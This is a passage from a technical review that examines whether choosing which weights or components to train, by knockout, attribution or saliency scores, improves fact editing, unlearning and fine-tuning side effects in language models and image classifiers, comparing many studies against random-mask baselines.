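Training almost any of these places taught the model nearly all the new answers, but its accuracy on rephrased questions depended much more on the place. That accuracy was highest after training in early layers, roughly 3 to 8, with a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25, and it was higher after training larger modules than single matrices. General abilities, measured on mathematics, exam questions and translation, also peaked after training in early and later layers, but training the later layers preserved them better. They were also better preserved when Yang and colleagues trained a single MLP matrix rather than a larger module.

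The best compromise was the MLP's output matrix in layer 22 of Llama, the whole of layer 23 in Mistral, and the MLP's output matrix in layer 6 of Qwen. Methods based on causal tracing usually edit early layers, so they would have edited near the best place in Qwen but not in Llama or Mistral.

Fine-tuning in a place chosen this way worked for far more edits than researchers usually attempt. Yang and colleagues made 100,000 edits to Qwen2.5-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. The model gave the new answer to 99.8 per cent of the trained questions and 57.6 per cent of the rephrased ones, while its average score on general tests fell only from 64.8 to 62.5. Instead of repeating the search in the larger models, they trained either the layer with the same number as in the 7-billion-parameter model or the layer at the same relative depth, and both worked well.

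In a comparison on 3,000 edits, the method's success rate was on average 34 points above that of the next best. This lead is weak evidence about the effect of location, because the rival methods also trained differently. The sweep is better evidence because it changed only the location. Location barely affected whether an edit succeeded, but it did affect the side effects. A score might therefore still predict side effects, but Yang and colleagues did not calculate knockout scores for the 160 locations, so we don't know whether such scores would have picked the good ones.

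### Erasing facts from the right weights or random ones

Unlearning is a harder test than editing because the model must lose some knowledge without losing the rest. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tried to make two models forget a tenth of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. They used three existing methods to rank the models' value vectors (the fixed vectors that MLP neurons add to the stream) by relevance to the unwanted facts. For each ranking, they trained only the top 10 per cent. For comparison, they trained a random 10 per cent in the same way.

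The random vectors did better than the three methods. On a measure of the trade-off between forgetting and retention, where higher is better, they scored 0.529 in Llama-3.1-8B, against 0.491 to 0.525 for the methods, and 0.582 in OLMo-2-7B, against 0.508 to 0.542. The lead over the best method in Llama is tiny, but random vectors also did clearly better in that model on a second measure, which compares forgetting at the point where each model has lost 5 per cent of its general performance. Two of the methods were designed to choose individual weights or LoRA modules, so adapting them to value vectors may have put them at a disadvantage.

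Perhaps these methods simply looked in the wrong place. To find out whether the right place would help, Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew the answer:

1. They trained a model on the facts it should keep, using all its weights.
2. They picked a random 10 per cent of the value vectors and trained only those on the facts it would later have to forget.
3. They tried to erase those facts by training either the same vectors or an equally large random set that did not overlap with them.

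The experiment covered four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, giving 16 comparisons. None showed a significant difference, and every p-value was above 0.3. With one method in Llama, for example, the true location scored 0.619 and the random one 0.625. Five random seeds are too few to rule out a small advantage, but the average scores differed by no more than 0.007 on this measure.

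Standard unlearning methods adjust weights according to the model's final output, so they might not benefit from knowing where to train. Lee and colleagues therefore also trained each MLP layer to reproduce its output from before the model learned the unwanted facts. Training the random vectors worked about as well as training the true ones. They conclude that the set of parameters a developer must change is not strictly determined.

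### Saliency masks and random masks in image classifiers

Researchers have had a similar debate about unlearning in image models. A popular method, SalUn, trains only the weights in a "saliency mask", which are those with the largest gradients on the data to be forgotten. Unlike a knockout score, saliency does not factor in a weight's current size. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the mask matters by comparing it with a random mask of the same size and with no mask. They used ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and two picture datasets, one with 10 classes and one with 100. In each run, they trained the network to forget one class.

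All three versions stopped naming the forgotten class altogether. To test whether the network still represented the class internally, Habbati and colleagues averaged its internal vectors for five pictures of that class. The table gives the percentage of other pictures of the class whose vectors were closer to this average than to the averages for other classes.

| Weights trained | Recovery with 10 classes (%) | Recovery with 100 classes (%) |
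|---|---|---|
| Saliency mask | 93.2 | 25.5 |
| Random mask | 93.9 | 26.7 |
| All weights | 93.6 | 27.4 |
| Early layers only | 92.1 | 59.0 |
| Network retrained without the class | 41.5 | 25.5 |
| Untrained network | 25.5 | 22.4 |

With 10 classes, the saliency mask and the random mask were equivalent within a margin of 5 points, and both left the erased class much easier to recover than retraining from scratch did. With 100 classes, the results varied too much to show whether the masks were equivalent on this test, but they were again equivalent on a second test, which trained a simple classifier on the internal vectors.

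Habbati and colleagues traced this to the gradient. With 10 classes, about 92 per cent of the gradient's squared size was in the later part of the network before they applied any mask, so most of the change happened there whichever mask they used. The saliency masks were also barely specific to a class. A mask for one class overlapped with masks for other classes about as much as with a mask computed from the pictures to be kept.

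They then froze the late layers and trained only the early ones. Accuracy on the class still fell to between 0 and 4 per cent, so forgetting at the output didn't require changing the late layers. But the choice of layers did affect what remained inside the network. With 100 classes, training the early layers left recovery at 59 per cent, far above the other versions. These are small image networks, and the main saliency and random masks each covered half the weights, so the result may not carry over to a language model or a much smaller mask.

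### Training the components that look up a fact

The strongest evidence for choosing by location comes from separating two steps in how a model recalls a fact. When a model reads an athlete's name, some MLP layers add information about the athlete's sport to the stream. Later components extract that information and turn it into an answer. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) call the first step fact lookup. They argue that scores based on the final output, including causal tracing and attribution patching, tend to rank the extraction components higher because those components affect the answer most directly.

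To find the lookup layers for sports, they trained simple classifiers called probes to read the athlete's sport from each layer's output, then chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. For more varied facts, they used patching, first to find the components that affected the answer directly, then to find the MLPs that affected it mainly through those components. So their method still uses patching, but measures its effect on an intermediate step.

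They then fine-tuned Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to give new answers, training only the lookup layers or a set of components chosen another way, such as random components or random MLPs. Most of these sets had the same number of parameters. The training data also contained general text and facts the models were meant to keep.

The differences appeared when the test departed from the training prompts. In one task, the models learned a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. On multiple-choice questions about these athletes, models trained at the lookup layers gave the new answer more often than the rest, with a lead of more than 40 per cent. Guo and colleagues then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited at the lookup layers recovered about 20 per cent of the lost knowledge, while those edited at locations chosen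 by causal tracing recovered up to 63 per cent. Probes could still read the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of the models edited using causal tracing.

Training components chosen by their effect on the output often worked no better than training the whole model, which agrees with Hase and colleagues. But training the lookup layers worked better than either. On the more varied facts, it also caused slightly fewer unwanted changes to facts about similar subjects.

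The advantage did not extend to changing the answer for every athlete in a sport, where most ways of choosing components performed about equally. The relearning test was informative for only one of the tasks, because the models relearned the knowledge too easily in another and hardly at all in the rest. The researchers also had to identify the lookup layers by hand for each dataset.

In *CLUE*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) build on their earlier method for telling AND gates from OR gates. They find one circuit for the knowledge to forget and another for an ability to keep, convert both into a logical formula, and use a solver to sort the neurons into those that can change without breaking the second circuit, those that should stay frozen, and those that serve both circuits. They train the first group only to forget, and the last group to forget and retain together.

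When the goal was to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge but keep the ability to classify film reviews, this method removed slightly more of the knowledge than the best rival method and classified reviews much more accurately afterwards (91.0 per cent against 77.1). But average accuracy on seven unrelated tests fell from 62.4 to 38.8 per cent, hardly better than the rival's 38.4. Protecting the circuit for one ability did little to protect abilities that the researchers had not listed. Their main comparison also did not include a random mask of the same size.

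### Planting facts in known weights

All these studies of ordinary models lack an independent record of where the knowledge is. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) created one in *LACUNA* by training new knowledge into known weights. They continued training OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on text that included details of 1,200 invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5 per cent of the eligible weights. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change them all.

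Three of the groups supplied people to forget and three supplied people to remember. Boglioni and colleagues tested three existing unlearning methods: AlphaEdit, which builds on ROME; MemFlex, which uses gradients to choose modules; and SimNPO, which trains without locating anything first. They compared these with an "oracle" that trained only the weights of the groups to be forgotten. It used a simple objective that made the details to forget less likely and the details to keep more likely.

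The location score compares the changes an unlearning method made to weights inside and outside the planted set. It is the chance that a randomly chosen weight inside the set shows more sign of targeted change than one outside, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives results for email addresses in the smaller model. The third column shows how much of the unwanted addresses the model still produced, and the last shows the change on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

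| Method | Location score | Unwanted text still correct (%) | Probability of answers to keep (%) | Change on MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 4.5 | +0.1 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 1.7 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100.0 | −1.8 |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6 | 99.9 | −1.2 |

The existing methods missed the planted weights almost completely, and the results were similar for other details and for the larger model. The oracle's low side effects are more interesting than its high location score, which was expected because it could change only the planted weights. In the larger model, SimNPO erased the details well but lost 25 to 31 points on MMLU, while the oracle lost at most 1.5. MemFlex often erased the details as well as the oracle did, but it assigned a much lower probability to the answers it should have kept.

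Boglioni and colleagues also tried to recover the erased details by fine-tuning the models on other people's details. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses, but it had no advantage over SimNPO for phone numbers and driving licences, and in one setting MemFlex leaked nothing.

The study reports no test of the oracle's objective on a random mask of the same size. The oracle differed from the other methods in how it trained as well as where, so its advantage may not come from location alone.

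### Why do the results disagree?

Lee and colleagues compared training the true location with training a random one, which LACUNA did not do, and found that the true location had no advantage. But they had first taught their models the facts to keep using all the weights, so the vectors that later received the unwanted facts were already helping to store the facts to keep. Training the true location could therefore disturb those facts about as much as training a random one. A true location should help most when little else depends on the same weights. In LACUNA, the people to forget and the people to remember had separate weights, so the oracle could erase one group without touching the weights assigned to the other.

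The studies also tested erasure differently. Lee and colleagues did not retrain their models to see whether the facts returned. In Guo and colleagues' work and in LACUNA, some of the clearest benefits of location appeared when retraining or a new question format made models that had seemed to forget give the old answers again. A change almost anywhere can override a fact on the prompts used in training, but location seems to matter more for the harder task of removing information that other prompts could retrieve.

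This also explains how the choice of where to edit can matter even when knockout scores don't identify the right place. Scores based on the final output are highest for the components that most affect the answer on the tested prompt. For a recalled fact, these may be extraction components, like the name movers that copy "Mary" to the output in GPT-2 Small. Training them can change the answer but leave the fact in the stream for other components to use, which is more likely when the network has redundant components.

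Boglioni and colleagues imposed the locations in LACUNA by restricting training, so it doesn't show that every fact is stored in a specific place. The models also memorised fewer details than they did when every weight could change, and with only 1 or 2 per cent of the weights available, they did not memorise enough to be useful. In a model trained normally, the same details may be spread over many weights that are also used for other things. Even a perfect score could not then give the developer a set of weights to retrain that held only those details. Boglioni and colleagues suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during the original training, so that nobody has to search for it afterwards.

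## Do knockout scores limit side effects when a model learns a new task?

Most fine-tuning teaches a model something broader than a single fact, such as how to answer a type of question, and the developer wants everything else to stay the same. The CircuitKIT paper directly compares training components chosen by score with training components chosen at random. In July 2026 Seth and colleagues trained three versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with about 3 billion parameters, using the same settings and the same 500 examples from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. They trained only the 30 per cent of components with the highest scores on BoolQ in the first version, a random 30 per cent in the second, and all the weights in the third.

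To look for side effects, they measured how well each model predicted ordinary text from Wikipedia. The measure, perplexity, is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/11 would have a perplexity of 11. Lower is better, and the model started at 11.05.

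| Score used for the mask | Accuracy, chosen mask (%) | Accuracy, random mask (%) | Accuracy, all weights (%) | Perplexity, chosen mask | Perplexity, random mask | Perplexity, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBCircuit | 69.7 | 66.7 | 67.7 | 12.1 | 11.7 | 14.2 |
| EAP-IG | 67.0 | 66.3 | 66.3 | 12.0 | 13.9 | 20.6 |
| EAP | 65.3 | 65.7 | 68.3 | 14.1 | 13.8 | 22.0 |
| Taylor | 69.0 | 66.3 | 66.3 | 11.6 | 13.9 | 20.6 |

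EAP applies attribution patching to the connections between components, and EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the normal and altered runs. IBCircuit trains a soft mask that preserves the task while shutting off as much of the model as possible. Taylor uses gradients to estimate how much deleting a part would raise the loss, like the first term of the ablation formula.

The scores did not help the models learn BoolQ. Averaged over eight scoring methods and two models, accuracy was 0.1 percentage points lower with the chosen mask than with the random one. The best result, for IBCircuit, was 3 points above its random mask, or nine of the 300 test questions. With so few questions, chance alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 2.7 points.

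Training every weight raised perplexity on ordinary text to 22, which means the model assigned the correct next token a typical (geometric mean) probability of 4.5 per cent, half of what it assigned before training. Training with either kind of mask avoided most of this increase. Perplexity was lower with the chosen masks than with the random ones in two rows of the table and higher in the other two.

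### Why compare with a random mask?

The EAP-IG mask gave slightly better accuracy than full fine-tuning and a perplexity of 12.0 instead of 20.6. Random masks of the same size did about as well, so the improvement can't be attributed to the scores and doesn't support locate-then-tune.

Seth and colleagues conclude that freezing any 70 per cent of the model protects it, because a smaller trainable part limits how far the model can drift. A rough calculation supports this. If an optimizer such as Adam moves each trainable weight by about the same amount, training 30 per cent of the weights shortens the update to $\sqrt{0.3}$, or about 55 per cent, of its usual length. Full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate would also shorten the update and might protect the model just as well, but Seth and colleagues did not test this.

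The task may also have been too easy to show whether one mask was better than another. The model's accuracy before training was 41.3 per cent, worse than guessing, but it scored 75.5 per cent on BoolQ under the testing procedure used in the paper's pruning study. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from learning the test's answer format, which the model could probably do with many different sets of weights. The mask was also large, at 30 per cent of the model, so a random mask would contain, on average, 30 per cent of the components that the score would have chosen. The results could differ for a harder task or a mask covering 1 per cent of the model.

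The masks came from one random seed, and some comparisons shared the same random-mask run, so the 16 differences behind the average are not independent. The second model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, was unstable when all its weights were trained on 500 examples, so its comparison with full fine-tuning is unreliable. Repeating the search for a circuit could also produce a different mask. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that circuits changed substantially when researchers resampled the data, paraphrased the prompts or altered the search settings.

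CircuitKIT's own checks were more reassuring. Circuits found from three samples of the data had pairwise overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92, where overlap is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. But these circuits kept 70 per cent of all components, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.54.

This experiment tests Prediction 1 more directly than Prediction 2. It scored components by their importance for BoolQ and used masks to train the ones that mattered most. A direct test of Prediction 2 would score components on ordinary text and train those whose removal didn't hurt the model's performance on it. The perplexity results are relevant to Prediction 2 only if components that matter for BoolQ tend to matter less for other text.

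Heads with high knockout scores on one task may also matter for others. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes an experiment on a model with 144 attention heads. Researchers chose the five heads that most affected a copying task when knocked out. On new examples, knocking out these heads had an average effect of 0.412 nats (a unit of log-probability), compared with 0.029 for random heads, and none of 1,000 random draws had as large an effect. But knocking out the same five heads also had an effect of about 0.273 on arithmetic. The difference between the two effects, 0.139, was within the middle 90 per cent of differences for random draws (−0.130 to 0.163). The chosen heads mattered, but there was little evidence that they mattered specifically for copying, so training such heads could easily disturb other tasks.

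### Does a score predict changes that resemble it?

The same scores mattered far more when Seth and colleagues used them for pruning. They set the lowest-scoring 30 per cent of the attention heads and MLP components to zero and tested the model on BoolQ without retraining it. The table shows the pruned model's accuracy as a percentage of the original 75.5 per cent.

| Score used for pruning | Accuracy kept (%) | Perplexity |
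|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 102.7 | 93.6 |
| IBCircuit | 98.6 | 156.2 |
| EAP-GP (a variant of EAP-IG) | 92.7 | 56.0 |
| EAP | 86.6 | 90.0 |
| EAP-IG | 57.1 | 35.5 |
| Random | 51.9 | About 340,000 |

Deleting a random 30 per cent of the model wrecked it, although training a random 30 per cent did no harm. The two scores that kept the most accuracy, Taylor and IBCircuit, also come close to measuring the effect of deletion. Taylor estimates how much harm deleting a part does, and IBCircuit looks for a mask under which the task still works. The scores ranked differently on perplexity, where EAP-IG was best, so a score can preserve general text fairly well and still lose the task it was calculated for.

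Researchers often judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how well it reproduces a behaviour when they disable everything else. CircuitKIT calculates this as

$$F = \frac{y_{\text{circuit}} - y_{\text{altered}}}{y_{\text{normal}} - y_{\text{altered}}},$$

where $y$ is the measure of the behaviour. The result is 1 if the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour and 0 if it does no better than the model does on the altered prompt. Patching faithfulness gives the components outside the circuit their values from the altered prompt. Ablation faithfulness sets them to zero or to an average.

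The two versions can give very different results. In one test, a circuit for refusing harmful requests recovered 85 per cent of the behaviour under patching. When the researchers set everything outside the circuit to zero, the model was more likely to comply with the requests than to refuse them. Faithfulness tests also vary in other ways. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices, including whether to ablate whole components or the connections between them.

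Across ten scoring methods, patching faithfulness had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the accuracy kept after pruning, so the methods with more faithful circuits tended to be worse guides to what could be deleted. This figure comes from one model and one task. The runs are part of a wider audit by the same group, *Faithfulness is not actionability*, which was under review when the CircuitKIT paper appeared. Seth and colleagues report that the correlation changes sign between tasks in that audit, so more faithful circuits are not always worse for pruning.

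Seth and colleagues also tested quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory. They used each score to choose which components to keep at higher precision, and stored the rest as 3-bit weights, which can take only eight values. Ablation faithfulness correlated with the accuracy kept at +0.73 (p = 0.031), while patching faithfulness correlated at only +0.23, which was not statistically significant. Their explanation is that setting outputs to zero resembles quantization error more closely than swapping in outputs from another prompt does.

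This suggests that, in general, a score predicts the effects of an intervention well when it is based on a similar change to the network. The rule fits the formulas for ablation and training, and it would explain why scores based on removal helped with pruning but not with fine-tuning. Tests that check a score by removing parts would not reveal this limit, since a score could pass all of them and still be a poor guide to training. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compares scores for rows of neuron weights in five language models and notes that pruning and circuit research both rely on the assumption that such scores find the parts that matter.

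However, the evidence for the rule is weak. The quantization result is based on nine averages and would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for the three correlations reported with it. Pruning sets components to zero, so ablation faithfulness should predict the effects of pruning even better than the effects of quantization. The paper doesn't report the correlation for pruning, which would be the most useful check.

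### When does the choice of layers matter?

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that the choice of which layers to train can matter a great deal. They trained image classifiers on one set of pictures, then adapted them to another by training a single block of layers. The best block depended on what had changed. For blurred or noisy pictures, training the first block worked best, and on one dataset it beat training the whole network by almost 3 percentage points. When only the labels had changed, training the last layer worked best.

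Two datasets from real applications show how large the differences can be. The figures are accuracies on the new pictures, in per cent.

| Layers trained | Tissue slides from other hospitals | Satellite pictures from other regions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 35.5 |
| All | 92.3 | 38.9 |
| Embedding layer (the first) | 95.6 | 36.0 |
| First three | 92.5 | 39.8 |
| Last three | 87.5 | 44.9 |
| Last layer | 90.1 | 36.9 |

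The earliest layer was the best to train for differences between hospitals, because hospitals vary in lighting, which affects the raw picture. Regions differ in the shapes of their buildings, which later layers may represent. In a harder test, the network adapted continuously to a stream of corrupted, unlabelled pictures. Training all its weights reduced accuracy from 46.5 to 1.8 per cent, while training only the first block raised it to 49.0.

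These results support choosing which layers to train, but not using knockout scores to choose them. The useful information was what had changed in the data, and a knockout of the original network can't reveal that. Lee, Chen and colleagues also chose layers automatically, using the gradients on the new data. This could beat training every layer, but it did not beat the best choice made by hand. They mainly measured accuracy on the new pictures, so the study provides little evidence about abilities that a developer wants to preserve.

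The large effect of location here may also be compatible with the null result in CircuitKIT. Training only one block keeps every other layer fixed, so picking the wrong block can leave the network unable to adapt. A random 30 per cent mask almost certainly includes weights in every layer, and it may work well because some of them are the right ones.

### Forgetting depends on how much the model learns

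Location can also affect forgetting by limiting how much a model can learn. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer reliably and 8,000 about facts it didn't know. They then tested it on other questions it had answered correctly before training, and counted each new mistake as a hallucination caused by fine-tuning.

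The model learned the question format within an epoch or two, and its accuracy on the other questions reached 93 per cent. As it began to learn the unknown facts, that accuracy fell by about 15 points. When the training data contained only facts it already knew, there was no such fall. Kaplan and colleagues then repeated the experiment with different groups of weights frozen.

| Weights trained | New facts learned (%) | Old facts still correct (%) |
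|---|---|---|
| One of the four types of attention matrix | 0.5–0.6 | 90.1–92.7 |
| All attention weights | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| MLP output matrices | 8.6 | 91.8 |
| MLP input matrices | 24.2 | 88.3 |
| All MLP weights | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| All weights | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| All weights, with no new facts in the data | – | 95.8 |

Once a group of weights learned more than a few new facts, the model forgot more old ones. Kaplan and colleagues argue that the amount learned drives the forgetting, and that the choice of weights matters only because it limits that amount. Among the groups that learned almost nothing, accuracy on old facts still varied by three points, so the relationship is not quite as perfectly ordered as they describe.

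Experiments with larger models support the argument against the simpler rule that attention weights are safe to train. The small model's results could suggest that rule, but in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, training all the attention weights still let the model learn enough new facts to cause forgetting. These models avoided forgetting only when a single type of attention matrix was trained.

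The experiment did not use knockout scores, and the groups differed in size as well as in kind, so it can't show whether a well-chosen mask would work better than a random one. It does show that low forgetting is weak evidence that a mask is good, because the mask may have prevented the model from learning. A fair comparison therefore requires checking that the model learned equally well with each mask, as it roughly did with the CircuitKIT masks on BoolQ.

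Changing the training objective worked much better than freezing when the goal was to teach the model new facts. Self-distillation adds a penalty that keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of a copy saved after the first epoch. With this penalty, the model learned 93.4 per cent of the new facts and kept 90.8 per cent of the old ones, even though every weight could change. Elastic weight consolidation, which protects weights according to their sensitivity, kept only 82.6 per cent of the old facts while learning about as many new ones. But Kaplan and colleagues had to estimate the sensitivities from a sample of facts the model already knew, because they didn't have its original training data.

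The training method may also affect how much of a circuit survives. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares circuits in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before and after training on science questions. Supervised fine-tuning removed attention heads from the original circuit in all 36 layers, especially the middle and later ones. After reinforcement learning, most layers kept more of the original circuit's heads than they lost. A head can drop out of a circuit without the model losing the ability that circuit supports, so this is only indirect evidence about side effects.

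Which facts the model learned mattered as much as how many. Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from parts of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes for names. Learning a million places with realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points. Learning a million places with codes lowered it by no more than 4, although the model had learned both sets completely.

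They also replaced one or two tokens of each realistic name with random ones. The more closely the model's internal vectors for the new names resembled those for real cities before training, the more it forgot:

| Names in the training data | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy after 10,000 facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
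| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

To explain this, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's knowledge as one matrix that converts a vector for a place into scores for countries. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the scores for Milan by

$$\text{change} = \eta \times \text{answer term} \times (k_{\text{Bergadena}} \cdot k_{\text{Milan}}),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $k$ is the vector for each place. The answer term depends on which country the model is learning. If the two vectors are similar, the push towards Greece affects Milan too. This has the same form as the formula for how learning one example changes another, with the similarity of the vectors in place of $K$, so knockout scores miss it for the same reason.

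### Removing what fine-tuning added

Ablation after fine-tuning can also show which of the learned changes the model relies on. In *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026) studied RankLLaMA-7B, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned with LoRA to rank passages by their relevance to a search query. They restored an attention head's weights from before the training instead of setting the head to zero. This measures the contribution of what the head learned during fine-tuning rather than that of the whole head.

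An "omit" test removed the attention update from one head, layer or group of six layers and kept it everywhere else, to find which updates were necessary. A "keep" test kept the attention update in only one head, layer or group, to check whether any were sufficient. Both tests left the MLP updates in place.

Training had raised the model's ranking score from 0.199 to 0.911, where 1 is perfect. Keeping only the attention updates in a group of layers between 10 and 18 raised the original model's score by more than 0.4, over half of the full gain. Omitting updates in that region also did the most damage. Elsewhere, some updates helped when kept on their own, but omitting them made little difference, and omitting the updates to several heads in layers 19 to 32 slightly improved the results. Perlman and colleagues interpret this as redundancy. If they are right, testing the update one part at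 a time would be as misleading as it is for the original network.

The MLP updates may have supplied some of the gain credited to the attention updates, because every keep test included them. Keeping the attention update in any one layer gave nearly the same gain, apart from layers 14 and 29, as one would expect if the MLP updates produced much of it. The paper doesn't report a test of the MLP updates without any attention updates, which would show how much they contribute. It does report a similar pattern in a second model, trained to rank longer documents, where the most important region was roughly layers 7 to 16. The tests used only 50 queries, and their irrelevant passages were chosen at random, which makes them easier to reject than nearly relevant ones.

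Even a clean keep test would not show what happens if a developer trains only layers 10 to 18 from the start. The updates in those layers developed alongside updates everywhere else and may depend on them. If a mask limited training to those layers, they would have to learn the task without the other updates and might learn it differently.

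## Can the effects of fine-tuning be forecast in other ways?

Fine-tuning a model on a new task often changes which components matter for that task. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on IOI and three other tasks common in circuit research, and listed the 50 highest-scoring components before and after. Only 18 to 24 per cent of the components on the later list were also on the earlier one. Some of this difference may be noise, and the paper doesn't report how well the lists from two separately trained models would agree.

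### Extrapolating scores along the path of training

To estimate the later scores in advance, Chen and colleagues start with a very short trial run. They train the model once through 1 per cent of the data, at 1 per cent of the normal learning rate, and record the change in the weights, $\Delta$. They then treat full training as a longer move in the same direction. If $s_c(\theta)$ is the attribution-patching score of component $c$ when the weights are $\theta$, the forecast is

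$$s_c(\theta_{\text{final}}) \approx s_c(\theta) + \tfrac12\big[S_c(\theta) + S_c(\theta + K\Delta)\big]\cdot K\Delta .$$

$S_c$ is the gradient of the score, or how fast the score changes with each weight. $K$ is the length of the full move in multiples of the trial move. The formula averages the slopes at the two ends of the path and multiplies that average by the distance. Suppose a component scores 0.1, and its score rises by 0.02 per trial move at the start of the path and 0.06 at the far end. With $K = 20$, the forecast is $0.1 + 0.04 \times 20 = 0.9$. Chen and colleagues average the forecasts for ten values of $K$.

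The forecasts were tested on Mistral-7B by training only the top-ranked 20 per cent of individual weights. The table gives percentage accuracy on the new task.

| Weights trained | Logic | Language understanding | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69.3 | 94.0 | 15.7 |
| Random | 88.3 | 95.0 | 43.8 |
| Highest scores in the original model | 87.5 | 95.5 | 55.8 |
| Highest scores after the trial run | 92.8 | 96.1 | 87.2 |
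| Highest extrapolated scores | 98.5 | 96.3 | 98.8 |

Scores from the original model beat a random mask by 12 points on arithmetic but made little difference elsewhere. Extrapolated scores beat the random mask by 55 points on arithmetic and 10 on logic. This is some of the best evidence that scores can be used to find good weights to train, although extrapolated scores are not knockout scores of the original model.

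The size of the gains is uncertain. The arithmetic questions had seven possible answers, so guessing would score about 14 per cent, and training all the weights barely beat that. Different settings might have helped the weaker methods. The language scores for the extrapolated masks are also exactly 10 points higher in this comparison than in the paper's main one, which looks like a misprint in one of the two.

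Chen and colleagues also tried a version that gives more LoRA parameters to higher-ranked weight matrices. On arithmetic, the model reached 76.4 per cent with a random allocation, 83.5 with one based on scores from the original model, 99.6 with scores from the trial model and 100 with extrapolated scores. So most of the benefit came from the trial run, and extrapolation added little except on harder sums, with up to seven digits or six steps. Extrapolated scores also did best on five- and six-step arithmetic in two larger models, LLaMA-2-13B and Qwen3-30B.

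These comparisons all concern Prediction 1. The paper reports how well models kept their general abilities only for its own method and five rival methods of choosing weights. Its own method did slightly better than the strongest rival. But the paper gives no such figures for random masks or for scores from the original model, so we can't tell whether extrapolation reduces side effects.

### Is the path of training straight?

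The extrapolation assumes that training keeps moving the weights in the direction of the trial run, but in practice the gradient changes as the model learns, so the direction changes too. Chen and colleagues test the assumption only indirectly. Their extrapolated top 50 components shared 28 to 36 per cent of its members with the top 50 of the fully trained model, compared with 18 to 26 per cent for scores from the original model and 18 to 22 per cent for scores from the trial model. The extrapolation is better than either, but it still misses about two-thirds of the fully trained model's top 50.

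A rough calculation suggests that the method doesn't extrapolate very far. Full training ran for three passes through all the data, so it took 300 times as many steps as the trial, and each step was about 100 times as large. If every step pointed the same way, $K$ would have to be about 30,000 to reach the end of full training. If the steps were like a random walk, $K$ would have to be about 1,700. Chen and colleagues tried values only up to 100, and the best ones were between 0 and 80.

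The results may therefore depend more on the initial direction of training than on a good estimate of where it ends. The size of the terms also suggests this. Even for the highest-ranked components, extrapolation added a term at least ten times as large as the original score, so the ranking mostly reflects how fast each component's score starts to grow.

Choosing $K$ is also a problem. Chen and colleagues found the best range for each task by comparing their forecasts with a fully trained model, which a developer would not have. They also trained a small classifier to predict $K$, but its training data came from the same comparison. If the path really were straight, it would be simpler to move the weights to $\theta + K\Delta$ and calculate the attribution scores there. Chen and colleagues don't report how their forecasts compare with this simpler method.

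### Scoring weights and examples together

DualSFT doesn't try to predict future knockout scores. It is the method from *One Algorithm, Two Goals*, by a different team also led by a Chen, that multiplies each weight's gradient on the training data by its gradient on a validation loss. Chen and colleagues define this product separately for every training example $n$ and weight $d$:

$$M_{nd} = \eta\, v_d\, g_{nd}.$$

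Here $g_{nd}$ is the gradient on that example, and $v_d$ is the validation gradient, which covers both the new task and the old abilities. A positive entry means that training this weight on this example should lower the validation loss. Adding up a column scores a weight, and adding up a row scores an example. A small made-up matrix shows how this works:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Score of the example |
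|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Example B | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Score of the weight | 4 | −3 | |

A developer who wanted one weight and one example would pick weight 1 and example A. But the two choices affect each other. Example B has a negative score only because of its effect on weight 2, so freezing weight 2 makes B helpful. DualSFT's selection does not account for this. In a test on Llama-3.2-3B, this reduced the predicted benefit by about 5 per cent when choosing examples and 4 per cent when choosing weights. Repeating the selection to correct for this improved the final results by at most 0.14 points.

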